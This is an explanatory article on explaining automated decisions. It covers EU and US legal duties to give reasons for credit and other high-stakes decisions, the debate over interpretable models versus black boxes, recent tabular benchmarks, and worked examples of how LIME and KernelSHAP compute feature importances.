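# Explaining AI decisions in high-stakes settings: why it is hard, and the Bayesian approach to reliable post-hoc explanations

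## What must an explanation of an automated decision do, and what makes it reliable?

An explanation of an automated decision describes why a computer model gave a particular output for one person or case. Lenders use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay, hospitals to flag disease, and courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Nobody can read the inner workings of many of these models, and explaining them has become a branch of machine learning, usually called explainable AI. Its most common product is a list of numbers that estimate how much each input counted towards the output. Running the same procedure again can give different numbers. Bayesian methods describe an unknown quantity by a probability distribution and update it as data come in. Applied to explanations, they give each number a range that shows how uncertain it is. How useful that range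 is depends on what people need the explanation for, and the law has begun to specify some of those needs.

### The legal duties

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified in court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was in fact good, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had neither supplied this information nor properly explained why it couldn't. The court that had to enforce this finding did not know exactly what the firm should disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

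The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data were used in the decision and how. The Court suggested that the firm could do this by telling her how far different data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. A firm that claims trade secrets must show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to such material. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains that the information must enable the customer to use a separate GDPR right, to express a view on the decision and contest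 it. Arthur Cox also cites an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the CJEU held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision where another company "draws strongly" on it. A rating agency therefore cannot avoid responsibility on the ground that the phone company made the final refusal.

CK had to ask for her explanation, but in the United States a creditor that turns down an applicant must send an adverse action notice listing the "principal reasons" even if the applicant doesn't ask. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read both the regulation and the purpose of the statutes behind it as requiring that those reasons accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision. The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), addressed notices for credit decisions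 based on complex algorithms in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). A later circular, CFPB (2023), addressed whether a lender using AI may tick reasons from the Bureau's sample form even when they do not accurately describe why it refused.

The CFPB has since withdrawn both circulars, along with other guidance, for a total of 67 documents on 12 May 2025. The first circular is listed in the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, and the second in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdraws 67 interpretive rules, policy statements* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn guidance in litigation (NCLC, 2025). American lenders must still give accurate reasons, but without the regulator's published interpretation of that duty, they have less official help on what it requires when they use a model they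 cannot interpret.

The third and newest duty comes from Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives a person the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), the system must belong to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act (critical infrastructure excepted), and the decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant impact that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Credit scoring qualifies. According to *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center for the Austrian consumer ministry, AI in medical devices is not covered because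 the Act regulates it through a different annex. A patient diagnosed with the help of such a device therefore has no claim under Article 86.

According to the same manual, a deployer should provide the main reasons, the personal data used, how far each criterion influenced the result, and how much the system contributed compared with the human staff. This is one institute's reading and does not bind courts. Still, the third item is nearly a definition of feature importance, so the legal demand has come close to the numbers that explanation software produces.

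The right in Article 86 is formally in force, but the rules defining the systems it covers are not. The manual gave 2 August 2026 as the date the article takes effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, has since amended the Act. The European Parliament and Council justified the Omnibus partly by delays in the technical standards and in the national authorities that were to supervise the Act. It changes neither the text of Article 86 nor, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms, the Act's general start date in August 2026. But it postpones to 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, along with most of the obligations on them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats Article 86 as having practical effect only from the later date. That seems the better reading,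 since an applicant can hardly invoke a right against a high-risk system before the rules that classify it as high-risk apply.

Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market before the postponed date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private bank that installed a scoring model this year and then left it unchanged might never have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation. For a customer like CK, the GDPR right to an explanation remains the usable one, and the Omnibus does not narrow it. Lawyers still disagree about how the two rights relate, and the Austrian manual advises people to claim both at once.

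### Who needs the explanation, and for what

Suppose a lender rejects every applicant whose estimated risk of default is 12% or more. The average estimate is 10%. One applicant's is 14%, and the lender's software attributes the 4-point difference to three factors. Her short credit history added 3 points, two missed payments added 2, and her income subtracted 1.

The applicant can use an explanation to contest the decision or to try to change the outcome. To contest it, she needs to see the data, in case one of the missed payments belongs to somebody else with the same name. The breakdown is less useful for changing the outcome. The 2 points are the share of this particular score that the software assigns to the missed payments. She can't use them to work out what her score would be with a clean record, because in a complicated model the effect of a missed payment may depend on the length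 of the credit history. Her largest item, the short history, will improve only with time. A statement of the kind the CJEU suggested would help her more, for instance that without the missed payments her risk would have been 11% and the lender would have approved the loan. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. A lender that supplies only feature importances, such as this breakdown, may leave her no better able to get the loan.

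A professional who works with the model, unlike the applicant, must decide whether to rely on its output in a given case. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. A loan officer who can overrule a score is in the same position. The AI Act treats this need separately from the applicant's. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Article 13 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The counterfactual that suited the applicant is of little use to the loan officer. He learns from it that a clean record would have changed the decision, but not whether the other 12 points of risk have a sensible basis.

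Developers and auditors look for faults in the model. A developer who has found a wrong prediction wants to know whether the model relied on a spurious feature, one that correlated with default in the training data but has no real connection to it. An auditor examines many decisions, often looking for small effects. Suppose that living in a certain district adds 0.3 points of risk. That effect is too small to appear in a short list of principal reasons, so refused applicants will not hear of it, but it causes the refusal of every resident whose risk would otherwise have fallen between 11.7% and 12%. An applicant's notice can therefore be accurate in every line and still be useless to the auditor. Conversely, an auditor might ask for the complete algorithm, which the CJEU has held does not count as an explanation for the customer.

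No description of a model, however accurate, can show that a decision was justified. Software can correctly report that an applicant's district counted in a credit decision without showing that the lender was entitled to count it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that current methods of generating explanations are inadequate for legal purposes, that the law should read the word "explanation" broadly, and that "justifiable AI" is the better goal. This objection is correct but incomplete, because a lender cannot justify its grounds, and an applicant cannot challenge them, without an accurate description of what they were.

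### The basic terms

Researchers in the field don't use terms consistently. Shanklin and colleagues note that some write "fidelity" or "completeness" where others write "faithfulness". The table gives one meaning for each term.

| Term | Meaning | In a loan decision |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | A model whose path from input to output a person cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret | A lender's score combines the output of 900 decision trees, or comes from a formula that applicants may not see |
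| Interpretable model | A model whose own form a person can read | A one-page table adds 20 points for a steady job, takes off 15 for each missed payment, and approves from 50 upwards |
| Post-hoc explanation | An account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after training | A program alters the applicant's data many times, watches how the score moves, and infers what counted |
| Local explanation | An explanation of one prediction, as opposed to the whole model | "Your short credit history raised your risk", as against "credit history matters most across our customers" |
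| Feature importance | The number an explanation gives to one input feature for one prediction | Missed payments: 2 points of added risk for this applicant |
| Faithfulness | How accurately an explanation reflects what the model does | The notice names missed payments, and this applicant's score does in fact depend on them |
| Consistency | Getting the same explanation when the method is rerun on the same input | The lender explains the same refusal on Monday and on Tuesday and gets the same numbers |
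| Stability | Getting similar explanations for nearly identical inputs | Two applicants who differ by €5 of monthly income receive much the same reasons |

A system can be a black box because it is secret or because it is too complex to understand, and these problems need different remedies. Disclosure is enough when the only problem is secrecy. If Dun & Bradstreet had used a one-page points table, CK would still have faced a black box, but a court could have solved the problem by ordering the firm to show her the page. Disclosing a complex model doesn't make it understandable, and post-hoc explanation exists mainly for such models.

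### What "reliable" means

Of the properties in the table, faithfulness comes closest to what the law requires. The CJEU asked for the principles "actually applied", and American notices must give the actual reasons for the model's decision. Consistency and stability are of little use without faithfulness. A lender that sent every refused applicant the same sentence about insufficient income would have a perfectly consistent and stable method, but most of its notices would be false. The CFPB's question about tick-box reasons concerned a similar practice.

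Faithfulness is of little practical use without consistency. If two runs on the same decision rank different factors first, such as credit history and missed payments, at least one ranking is wrong about the model, and an applicant who receives only one cannot tell whether it is the wrong one. Explanations should also be stable, meaning similar for similar people, but only where the model itself treats those people alike. A model with a rule that applies from an income of €2,000 treats applicants with €1,998 and €2,003 differently, so faithful explanations for the two should differ too.

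No finite procedure for explaining a complex model will be exactly right, so a user also needs to know how wrong the explanation might be. Suppose software estimates the importance of missed payments at 2 points and that of a recent change of address at 1.8, each give or take 0.5. If a notice had room for only one of them, the choice would be more or less by chance, and a careful lender would compute further or report both. Lenders do turn importances into reasons; Shanklin and colleagues examine one American bank's proposal to select them by ranking. The margins of error must also be accurate. If a lender attaches "95%" ranges to thousands of such estimates, about 95 in every 100 ranges should contain the true value. A range that is too narrow does more harm than no range, because it leads the loan officer to trust a figure he would otherwise have questioned.

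A reliable explanation is faithful to the model, comes out the same when someone repeats the procedure, and includes a correct margin of error. The last requirement goes beyond the law. A margin of error does not appear in the legal standards of "meaningful information" and "principal reasons", in the wording of Article 86, or in the Austrian manual's long list of what a deployer should disclose. Faithfulness is difficult to assess because researchers measure it in several ways, and these can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

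### Two routes

Model builders can explain decisions of this kind in two ways. One is to use an interpretable model from the start, such as the one-page points table. The reasons for a refusal are then the lines of the table where the applicant lost points. Reading them off involves no estimation, so the reasons are faithful, do not vary between runs, and need no margin of error. Everyone can see what the table does, although it may still predict badly or rest on unfair grounds.

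The other route is to train whatever model predicts best and explain it afterwards with a separate procedure. Every reliability problem described above arises on this route, because the explanation is an estimate of something the builder cannot inspect directly. Builders usually choose it because they believe a model simple enough to read would make more mistakes about who repays, who is ill or who reoffends.

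## Does a model have to give up accuracy to be explainable?

The idea that a model must give up accuracy to be explainable is known as the accuracy–interpretability trade-off. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the best-known attack on the idea. The dispute is hard to follow because people use the name for three separate claims. The first is that a model predicts worse the fewer terms it has. The second is that the best interpretable model for a task predicts worse than the best model of any kind. The third is that, in practice, a team that insists on an interpretable model will end up with worse predictions.

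### What brevity costs

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, turned the claim about brevity into something one can calculate. They count the simple steps it takes to build a model, such as the coefficients in a linear formula or the splits in a decision tree, and look for the most accurate model at each count:

minimise c(m) subject to L(m) ≤ ℓ

Here c(m) is the error of model m, L(m) is its number of steps, and ℓ is the limit on steps. Plotting the lowest error against ℓ gives the price of interpretability for a dataset. In their toy example, a linear formula estimates a child's age from height and weight. The average squared error is 2.04 with neither feature and 0.25 with both. Their figures imply that the best single-feature formula uses height and has an error of about 0.42.

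A longer formula never has to do worse than a shorter one on its own training data, because it can always set its extra coefficients to zero. It can do worse on new data if the extra terms have fitted noise. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) accepts that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, particularly in extremely small models, but denies that "interpretable" means "short". The toy example supports this. The full formula multiplies height by 2.12 and weight by −0.94. Someone who reads the height term first gets a rough estimate, which the weight term then corrects. Someone who starts with weight gets a rule under which heavier children are younger, and its error of 4.74 is worse than that of using no feature at all. The formula is the same length in either order, but it is much easier to follow with height first.

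The best interpretable model for a task cannot be more accurate than the best model of any kind, because interpretable models are included in that wider group. The size of any gap differs from task to task and can only be found by measuring it.

For the claim about practice, Rudin offers a counterexample from her own work. Her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, including free-text trouble tickets and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the team could read its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were produced, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate final models were sparse. This is one project described by a participant, and no second team worked on the same records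 with a black box. The project does show that a team can gain more from repairing its data than from changing its algorithm.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree, then trying a more flexible interpretable model, and adopting a complex one only if the gain is "both significant and relevant". Any team can use this procedure to find out how much accuracy it would give up by keeping an interpretable model.

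### Rudin's argument

Rudin's argument for replacing black boxes rather than explaining them has two premises. The first is that an explanation simpler than the black box can't be completely faithful to it, so it must be wrong for some inputs. Rudin treats an explanation as a second model that is supposed to reproduce the black box's behaviour. If it did so perfectly, it would be the same function, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one decision in ten, and a user who can't tell which ones has no reason to trust any particular explanation.

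This holds for an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, but an applicant who was refused a loan needs much less. "Your missed payments raised your score" can be true of her case even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the model. A method with an error rate of 10% can also still be useful. Doctors rely on tests with known error rates, and they order a second test when the first is inconclusive. People could treat an explanation the same way if it came with an accurate margin of error.

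Rudin's best reply concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so a linear approximation may attribute to race an effect that comes from age and criminal history, since both correlate with race. She claims only that this is possible, because the formula is secret. Her general point is sound, and it also applies to explanations of single decisions. A second model can match the outputs of the first while using different features, so matching outputs do not show that an explanation identifies the features the first model used.

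The second premise is that an accurate interpretable model probably exists. Many different models often describe the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect", after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's error. If the best model misclassifies 20% of cases and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 21%.

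Rudin argues that a finite dataset cannot single out one model, so the set of accurate models is often large. If these models predict differently from one another, some of them can probably be approximated well by a simpler function, which then also belongs to the set. She hedges at each step ("I suspect", "probably", "if this theory holds"). *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) formalizes the idea. It defines a measure of the set's size and proves that the set contains simpler models under stated assumptions.

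However, a large set of accurate models may not include one that people can read. For example, it could consist of ten thousand random forests that differ only in a few trees, all of them unreadable. Where an outcome depends on a combination of several features, every accurate model may have to be complicated. Even if a good short model exists, finding it can be very hard, as Rudin acknowledges, because the number of possible rule lists is enormous.

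Rudin's answer is that people should try, and she gives examples where it worked. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of if-then rules, found one for data from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. These three rules have about the same rates of true and false alarms as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain an error. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it does not show that three rules can match the best machine learning. Rudin does also cite studies in which standard and interpretable learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

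A contest in credit scoring provides more direct evidence. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did as well as the black boxes, and one built by a team that included her won a prize. She writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a black box. Much of this evidence comes from her own group, which is unusually good at building interpretable models.

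Rudin bases two policy proposals on this argument. The stronger would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker proposal would be useful even if the Rashomon argument were wrong, because organisations would measure accuracy in each case instead of relying on a general presumption.

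### How an additive model works

The winning FICO entry was an additive model. The general form is the generalized additive model (GAM), which gives each feature a curve of its own and adds up the values:

g(E[y | x]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y | x] is the expected outcome for a case with features x₁ to xₚ, which for a loan is the probability of default. β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve that converts the value of one feature into an amount to add or subtract. The function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which these amounts can be added. For probabilities, g is usually the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1 whatever the sum.

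The loan applicant had a 14% risk of default, and the average was 10%, or −2.20 in log-odds. If her short credit history adds 0.30 to that, her two missed payments add 0.20, and her income subtracts 0.10, the sum is −1.80, which is a risk of 14%. As with the points table, these contributions are the numbers the model itself adds up. The curves also show how her predicted risk would change if her record were different. If the curve for missed payments is at −0.05 for a clean record, then without the missed payments her sum would be −2.05 and her risk about 11%, below the lender's limit of 12%.

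The most widely tested modern version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), from Microsoft Research. Its training procedure cycles through the features many times. At each step, it fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, using only one feature, and adds the tree to that feature's curve. Boosted-tree programs such as XGBoost and LightGBM also add up many small trees, but each tree may combine several features, and a person cannot read hundreds of such trees together.

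A plain GAM cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. In a standard example, bicycle rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes on working days but have one broad peak around midday on days off. A GAM has only one curve for the hour, so it must average the two patterns. The usual remedy is to add terms for selected pairs of features, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), each shown as a coloured map instead of a curve. In a comparison in *BAM* (Koike, 2026), pairwise terms cut the EBM's typical error on bicycle rentals from 99.8 to 49.4.

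Pairwise terms also make the model harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) points out that a pairwise term belongs to two features jointly, so the prediction no longer splits into one contribution per feature, and no single plot shows what a feature does. In its study, 25 people answered questions about how the hour affects rentals. They got 34% right using a model with pairwise maps and 54% right using an alternative called CALM, which draws separate curves for working days and days off. The study was small and did not vary the order of the two models, but 34% is a poor score for a type of model that researchers usually call transparent. Koike adds that EBM's curves and maps are often so jagged that a practitioner cannot check them against what is known about the subject. Whether a model counts as interpretable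 therefore depends partly on how many terms it has and how smooth they are.

### The asthma pattern

In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model on American hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network predicted best, but another program produced readable rules from the same records, and a reader could see that one of them treated asthma as lowering a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

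The records contained this pattern because hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma as urgent cases, often in intensive care, and the extra care brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that made the prediction true. The researchers decided against using the neural network on patients because they could not tell what other patterns like this it had learned.

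Rich Caruana, who had worked on the neural network, returned to the problem with Yin Lou and other colleagues in *Intelligible Models for Healthcare* (2015). They trained a GAM with some pairwise terms on pneumonia records, and the asthma pattern appeared as a term that lowered the predicted risk. Because the model adds its terms together, experts could correct or delete that term without changing the others.

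Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those records contain the same pattern. Deleting the asthma term could make the model safer to use while lowering its measured accuracy. This limits what any accuracy comparison on a fixed dataset can show, including the ones below. Someone who knows that asthma is dangerous also has to look at the term, so a readable model isn't enough by itself.

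### What recent comparisons measured

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) repeats the common claim that the EBM is about as accurate as XGBoost and random forests (averages of many decision trees). Zhao and Welsch (2026) provide a test in *FlagGAM* on six well-known datasets. They randomly split each dataset into training and test data 1,000 times and used an EBM without pairwise terms. They measured the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random case with the outcome than to a random case without it. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

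| Dataset | Logistic regression | EBM, no pairs | XGBoost | XGBoost's lead over EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (Pima) | 0.836 | 0.855 | 0.866 | 0.011 |
| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.001 |
| Heart disease | 0.865 | 0.895 | 0.908 | 0.013 |
| German credit | 0.758 | 0.792 | 0.815 | 0.023 |
| Census income (Adult) | 0.903 | 0.921 | 0.928 | 0.007 |
| Bank marketing | 0.784 | 0.807 | 0.821 | 0.014 |

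XGBoost scored highest on all six datasets, by small margins. Moving from logistic regression, which fits a straight line to each numerical feature, to the EBM, which fits curves, always improved the score more than moving from the EBM to XGBoost. Two rule-based models, RuleFit and GLRM, stayed within 0.009 of the EBM on every dataset. The results give less support to the remark by Rudin and colleagues that it is often difficult even to beat logistic regression on tabular data, though that remark assumes some preparation of the data first.

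The largest gap is in credit. Given one borrower from each of the two outcome groups, XGBoost ranks the riskier one higher about 81.5% of the time, and the EBM does so about 79.2% of the time. A bank that makes a million loans might notice the difference, though a single applicant hardly would.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran a broader and stricter test in *TabArena*. They chose 51 datasets by hand from 1,053. They tried up to 201 settings for most of their 16 models, including the EBM, and combined the best settings into a weighted average. They ranked the models by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a model with a 400-point lead over another should beat it about 91% of the time. The top four were TabM (a neural network), LightGBM (boosted trees), RealMLP (a neural network) and CatBoost (boosted trees), so the EBM finished behind at least four black boxes.

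Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so the EBM's place outside the first four does not show how much accuracy it gives up. For this reason, TabArena also reports "improvability". *Distance from the Best*, in the documentation of the ranking tool evaluma, defines this as the average percentage by which a model would have to cut its error to match the best model on each dataset. If the best model on a dataset had an error of 10, a model with an error of 12.5 would have to cut its error by 20%. The EBM's score comes from a combination of several EBMs, which is harder to interpret than a single EBM.

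Interactions explain much of the gap between the EBM and boosted trees. Across the 24 datasets in *Interpretability-by-Design*, XGBoost beat an EBM without pairwise terms on 12 of 14 regression tasks but only 5 of 10 classification tasks. CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap for regression and 31% for classification. An EBM with pairwise terms did better still on eight of the 14 regression tasks, but it needed an average of about 14 maps per model.

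On small datasets the order can reverse. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) ranked six models by average error on regression datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten features. An EBM with four interaction terms had an average rank of 2.26, ahead of XGBoost at 3.30 and linear regression at 4.33. Caruana is a co-author, and again the ranks don't show how large the differences are.

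TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, won that comparison with an average rank of 1.63. It is a large neural network that its developers train in advance on many artificial tables. A user gives it a whole training table and the new cases, and it predicts the outcomes for those cases without further training. Jia and colleagues also used TabPFN to choose the EBM's interaction terms, so they used a black box to build a more readable model. TabPFN's second version also led in TabArena by a wide margin on datasets within its limits of 10,000 training rows and 500 features. Some of the researchers behind TabArena disclose that they also developed tabular foundation models.

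Boosted trees were the main rival of interpretable models when Rudin wrote, and on small tables these networks have since raised the accuracy that interpretable models must match. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 11 models on 142 datasets, found that open-source foundation models do well up to 100,000 training rows, but that tuned traditional methods beat them on larger data and on data whose rows fall into groups, such as repeated measurements of one patient. Traditional methods probably still do better on a large lender's data.

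Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, call these networks "fundamentally opaque" and partly address this by replacing the final layer so that every prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. On 55 datasets, accuracy stayed on par with existing foundation models. A loan officer could then see which earlier borrowers counted most in a refusal, but not why the network treats them as similar to the applicant.

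### Images, free text and the continuing demand for explanations

All these comparisons concern tables, where each column means something by itself. A sum of one-variable curves is of no use for images or text, because a single pixel of an X-ray or word in a doctor's letter means little alone. Rudin and colleagues grant that neural networks currently have the advantage on such data, but maintain that these networks can be made interpretable without losing accuracy. Their main example is a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It classifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows, and Rudin reports accuracy close to that of the original network.

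To do this, they openly change the meaning of the word. A person can see which sparrow's head the network matched and how much the match counted, but nobody can follow how the network computes the similarity. This is useful, but the network isn't readable in the way a points table or a GAM is, and no model that is readable in that way competes on images or free text.

People also want post-hoc explanations for models of tabular data, partly for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A company that charges for each prediction would lose that income if a public list of three rules predicted just as well. Interpretable models take more computing and subject knowledge to build, and they require trained analysts, whom many organisations lack. As Rudin notes, the GDPR requires an explanation but not an interpretable model, so a firm may keep its black box if it can explain it. Developers also need to find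 faults in models they already use. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine and nothing about the patient's lungs. She acknowledges that a post-hoc explanation would also have revealed this.

A lender whose boosted trees rank borrowers slightly better than any GAM it has tried therefore has to estimate the reasons for a decision from the model's inputs and outputs, as does a hospital that reads scans with a neural network. The usual methods for this are LIME and KernelSHAP.

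## How do LIME and KernelSHAP explain one decision, and why do repeated runs differ?

LIME and KernelSHAP explain a decision by altering the applicant's data in many ways, running the model on each altered copy (a perturbation), and fitting a simple formula to the outputs. They don't use the model's internals, so the same program works on boosted trees and neural networks.

Suppose a lender's model has refused a loan to a woman with high debt and a short job history. An analyst notes the refusal probability with only her debt changed to an ordinary level, with only her job history changed to a long one, and with both changed. The table gives each probability as an increase over the baseline, which is the probability with both changed.

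| High debt | Short job history | Refusal probability above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.30 |
| No | Yes | 0.10 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.60 |

Together the two features add 0.60, which is 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects. The extra 0.20 comes from their interaction. An explanation with one number per feature must either divide it between them or leave some of it out.

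### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The program works as follows.

1. It describes the case as a list of parts that are present (1) or absent (0). In a text the parts are words. In a photograph they are superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes N perturbations by switching off randomly chosen parts. A switched-off word disappears, and a switched-off superpixel turns grey.
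3. It queries the model on every perturbation and records the outputs.
4. It gives each perturbation a weight that falls with its distance from the original. The usual proximity kernel is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ is the kernel width.
5. It fits a linear surrogate to the weighted outputs.
6. It reports the surrogate's coefficients as the feature importances.

To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first choose K features in step 5 with the Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refit the linear model using only those features.

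LIME can expose serious faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that classified messages as being about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy on new data. LIME's explanation for one message listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

### Fitting the line

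The fit in step 5 is weighted least squares, usually with a small penalty:

minimise Σᵢ πᵢ [f(zᵢ) − φ·zᵢ]² + λ‖φ‖²

Here f(zᵢ) is the model's output on perturbation i, πᵢ is that perturbation's weight, and φ is the list of importances. The last term is a ridge penalty, which pulls the importances towards zero with strength λ. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, give the solution that LIME computes by default:

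φ̂ = (ZᵀWZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀWy

Z has one row per perturbation and one column per feature, W holds the weights on its diagonal, y lists the model's outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

Take the four rows of the lender's table as the perturbations, with equal weights and no penalty. Each feature is present in two rows, and both are present together in one. The outputs add up to 0.90 where debt is high and to 0.70 where the job history is short. The formula then amounts to two equations:

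2φ(debt) + φ(job) = 0.90

φ(debt) + 2φ(job) = 0.70

The solution is 0.367 for debt and 0.167 for job history. These sum to 0.533 rather than 0.60 because the line must pass through zero when both features are absent, and it cannot also match the other three rows.

Adding an intercept, a constant that the fit can choose freely, removes that restriction. The best line then has importances of 0.40 and 0.20 with an intercept of −0.05, and it misses every row by exactly 0.05. The importance of job history has risen by a fifth, although the model, the applicant and the perturbations are the same. Ribeiro and colleagues write the surrogate without an intercept, but *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes LIME as having one.

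The penalty also matters when there are few perturbations. With λ = 1 and no intercept, the four rows give coefficients of only 0.25 and 0.15. With 100 copies of each row, the coefficients are 0.365 and 0.167 because the data outweigh the penalty.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee based SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a joint profit among the players who contributed to it. Each player's share is the average amount the profit rises when that player joins, over every order in which the players could arrive. In SHAP, the features are the players and the model's output is the profit.

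There are two possible orders in the lender's example. If debt comes first it adds 0.30, and if it comes after job history it adds 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, so its Shapley value is 0.40. Job history adds 0.10 or 0.30, so its value is 0.20. The two features share the interaction equally, and their values sum to 0.60. For d features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

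The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, and the factorials give the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Most models cannot take an input with missing features, so v(S) needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average output given the values of the features in S. To compute this average, software often fills in the missing features with values from other people's records, as if the features were independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that KernelSHAP's correctness depends on this choice, and different choices can give different explanations of the same decision.

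Lundberg and Lee justify Shapley values by proving that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers must sum to the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination of features. They call the last condition "consistency", but it does not concern whether repeated runs agree.

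The formula needs the model's output for every set of features, which for 20 features means more than a million sets. Lundberg and Lee showed that weighted least squares gives the same answer if the penalty is zero and each perturbation has the weight

π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |z|) · |z| · (d − |z|) ]

where |z| is the number of features present and C(d, |z|) is the number of ways to choose that many out of d. With four features, a perturbation that has one or three of them present gets a weight of 0.25, and one with two present gets 0.125. LIME's kernel instead favours perturbations with nearly everything in place and discounts those with nearly everything missing. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the two kernels divide non-linear effects between features quite differently.

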